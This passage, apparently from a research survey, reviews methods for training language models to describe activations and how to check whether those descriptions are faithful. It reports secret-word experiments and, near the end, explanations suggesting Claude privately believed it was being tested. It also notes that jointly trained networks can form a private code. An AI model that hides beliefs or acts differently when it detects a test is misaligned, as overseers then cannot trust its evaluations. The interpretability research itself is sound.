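*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also trains language models to describe sparse-autoencoder features. With 12,000 training examples, larger explainers generally scored higher. Scores also tended to be higher for features from earlier layers, and the paper suggests this is because more layers remain to process the vector after it is inserted. If so, capacity should be measured by the part of the explainer after the insertion, not by the whole network. The experiment used different layers for models of different sizes, so its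 comparison of sizes is only approximate.

In other studies, the model explains itself, so the target grows along with the explainer. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains adapters that let Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters describe their own activations. As a control, each model described the same topics directly without naming them. Performance on the control levelled off at an intermediate model size, while descriptions from activations kept improving as the models grew. General knowledge therefore can't account for the whole gain, but the larger models' activations may be easier to describe.

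Studies that ask models to explain their own decisions, without training an explainer, have found different relationships between model size and explanation quality. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model has to edit an input so that its own prediction changes. Success rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. Weak models gave less helpful explanations, but above a modest level of capability, larger models did not consistently give more helpful ones. The tests differ, and finding an edit that changes a prediction may depend more on general skill than giving a helpful explanation does.

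### Guessing from context

A capable explainer may answer from its own knowledge instead of from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first checked whether common tests would reveal this. The tests ask for facts related to a subject in the text, such as a country's currency. A Llama explainer trained with LatentQA and given the activations answered 64 percent correctly on average, and so did an ordinary Llama given only the original text. With Ministral, accuracy was 61 percent from the activations and 68 percent from the text alone.

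The explainer in such a test doesn't receive the text, so it must use the activation, but it may only recover the text from it and then answer like any other reader. The researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations of one layer, and gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 64 percent. People who already have the text learn nothing new about the target from an explainer that works this way.

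To separate the two models' knowledge, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people, then gave the target only a person's name. When names matched stereotypes, the explainer named the right country 72 percent of the time, although it had never encountered these people. After the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, the explainer was right 3 percent of the time, and its answers fitted the original biographies better than the ones the target had learned. When the attributes were also invented, the explainer scored zero on every question.

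They then gave the explainer knowledge that the target lacked. An explainer trained on the invented world answered 27 percent of questions correctly on average when reading a target that knew nothing about that world. In a closely related test where the target did know the facts, it answered 24 percent correctly. Guessing alone would be right about a tenth of the time, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Still, the explainer did no worse when the target lacked the facts.

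The researchers conclude that an expressive explainer can fabricate answers. In these experiments, the explainer and target had the same architecture and about 8 billion parameters each, so the problem came from the explainer's knowledge rather than its parameter count. A smaller explainer would help only if it lacked the relevant knowledge. A larger explainer usually contains more knowledge, which makes it harder to tell whether a correct answer was a guess or a reading of the target.

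### Secrets that the explainer doesn't know

Asking about information that only the target has is the best way to answer the objection that the explainer is guessing. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle was built from the original model, which had never learned the word, and the word didn't appear in the text. The oracle still named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

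They also repeated the test with invented people and shuffled attributes. Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with the full training mixture. An explainer that guessed only from names should not reach 14 percent, so the oracles do read some information from the activations. The scores remain low, but the information may be hard to extract by any method, since a linear probe reached only 25 percent on a related dataset.

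In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data to make guessing less useful. Another language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. The explainer received activations from the first part only. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised its overall score, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Reading five adjacent layers instead of one, training on text that the target itself had written, and inserting the activations more strongly raised the score to 0.435. None of these changes involved a larger explainer.

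More activations helped too. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was higher than the score of an ordinary Qwen3-8B given the full text. On a set of narrow tasks, however, the oracles never outperformed simple linear probes, even with extra training. For a single yes-or-no question with enough labelled examples, a probe with a few thousand weights may work as well as an oracle with 8 billion.

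Wrong and empty answers are still common. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers of some released oracles were too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues reduced errors by asking the same question ten times and checking whether the answers agreed. On the secret-word task, 46.6 percent of single answers were right, compared with 94.3 percent in cases where at least 80 percent of the answers agreed, but only 19.4 percent of cases met that threshold. Checking for agreement filters out random errors, but it would not catch an explainer that always makes the same stereotyped guess.

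### An explainer as opaque as its target

If nobody understands how a language model produces its outputs, explaining it with another language model seems only to move the problem to the explainer. By contrast, people can inspect every weight of a linear probe. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an activation oracle does not show how it reached its answer and often guesses when it should be uncertain.

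People can check an explanation without understanding the explainer if the explanation makes a testable claim. In patching, for example, the explainer predicts what will happen when an activation changes, and anyone who can run the target model can make the change and compare the result with the prediction. If 64 of 100 randomly chosen predictions are right, the explainer's true accuracy on questions of that kind is probably between about 55 and 73 percent, however large or opaque the explainer is.

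This reply applies only to questions like those in the sample. The explainer is also still wrong about a third of the time, and a person using it doesn't know which answers are wrong. Li, Guo and colleagues say that when much is at stake, people should always confirm such explanations with more rigorous methods. In those cases, the explainer saves work mainly by suggesting what to test.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build a check into the training. Their explainer, a copy of the target, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. A second network, $R$, which consists of the target's early layers up to the one where $h$ was taken, turns the text back into an activation. Both learn to minimise

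$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

No human has to supply correct descriptions. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance of the activations.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Two networks that train together can develop a private code, as the selectors and predictors did earlier. The researchers make this less likely by starting both networks from text summaries and penalising the explainer for drifting from ordinary language. It is harder to rule out explanations that simply repeat the input text. The second network is made of the target's own early layers, so it could recompute much of the activation from that text.

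Interventions provide a stronger check. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about a carrot, the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, so the explanation had identified something that influences the output, though not the whole plan.

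The explanations also contained false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, an explanation might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true.

The explanations sometimes indicated that Claude believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so. Such claims are among the most useful but also the hardest to check, because there is no record of Claude's beliefs to compare them with. The researchers therefore checked whether the claims varied as expected. They were more frequent for test transcripts than for real use, and less frequent after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. A faithful explainer would produce this pattern, but so would one that recovered the text and recognised the test on its own.
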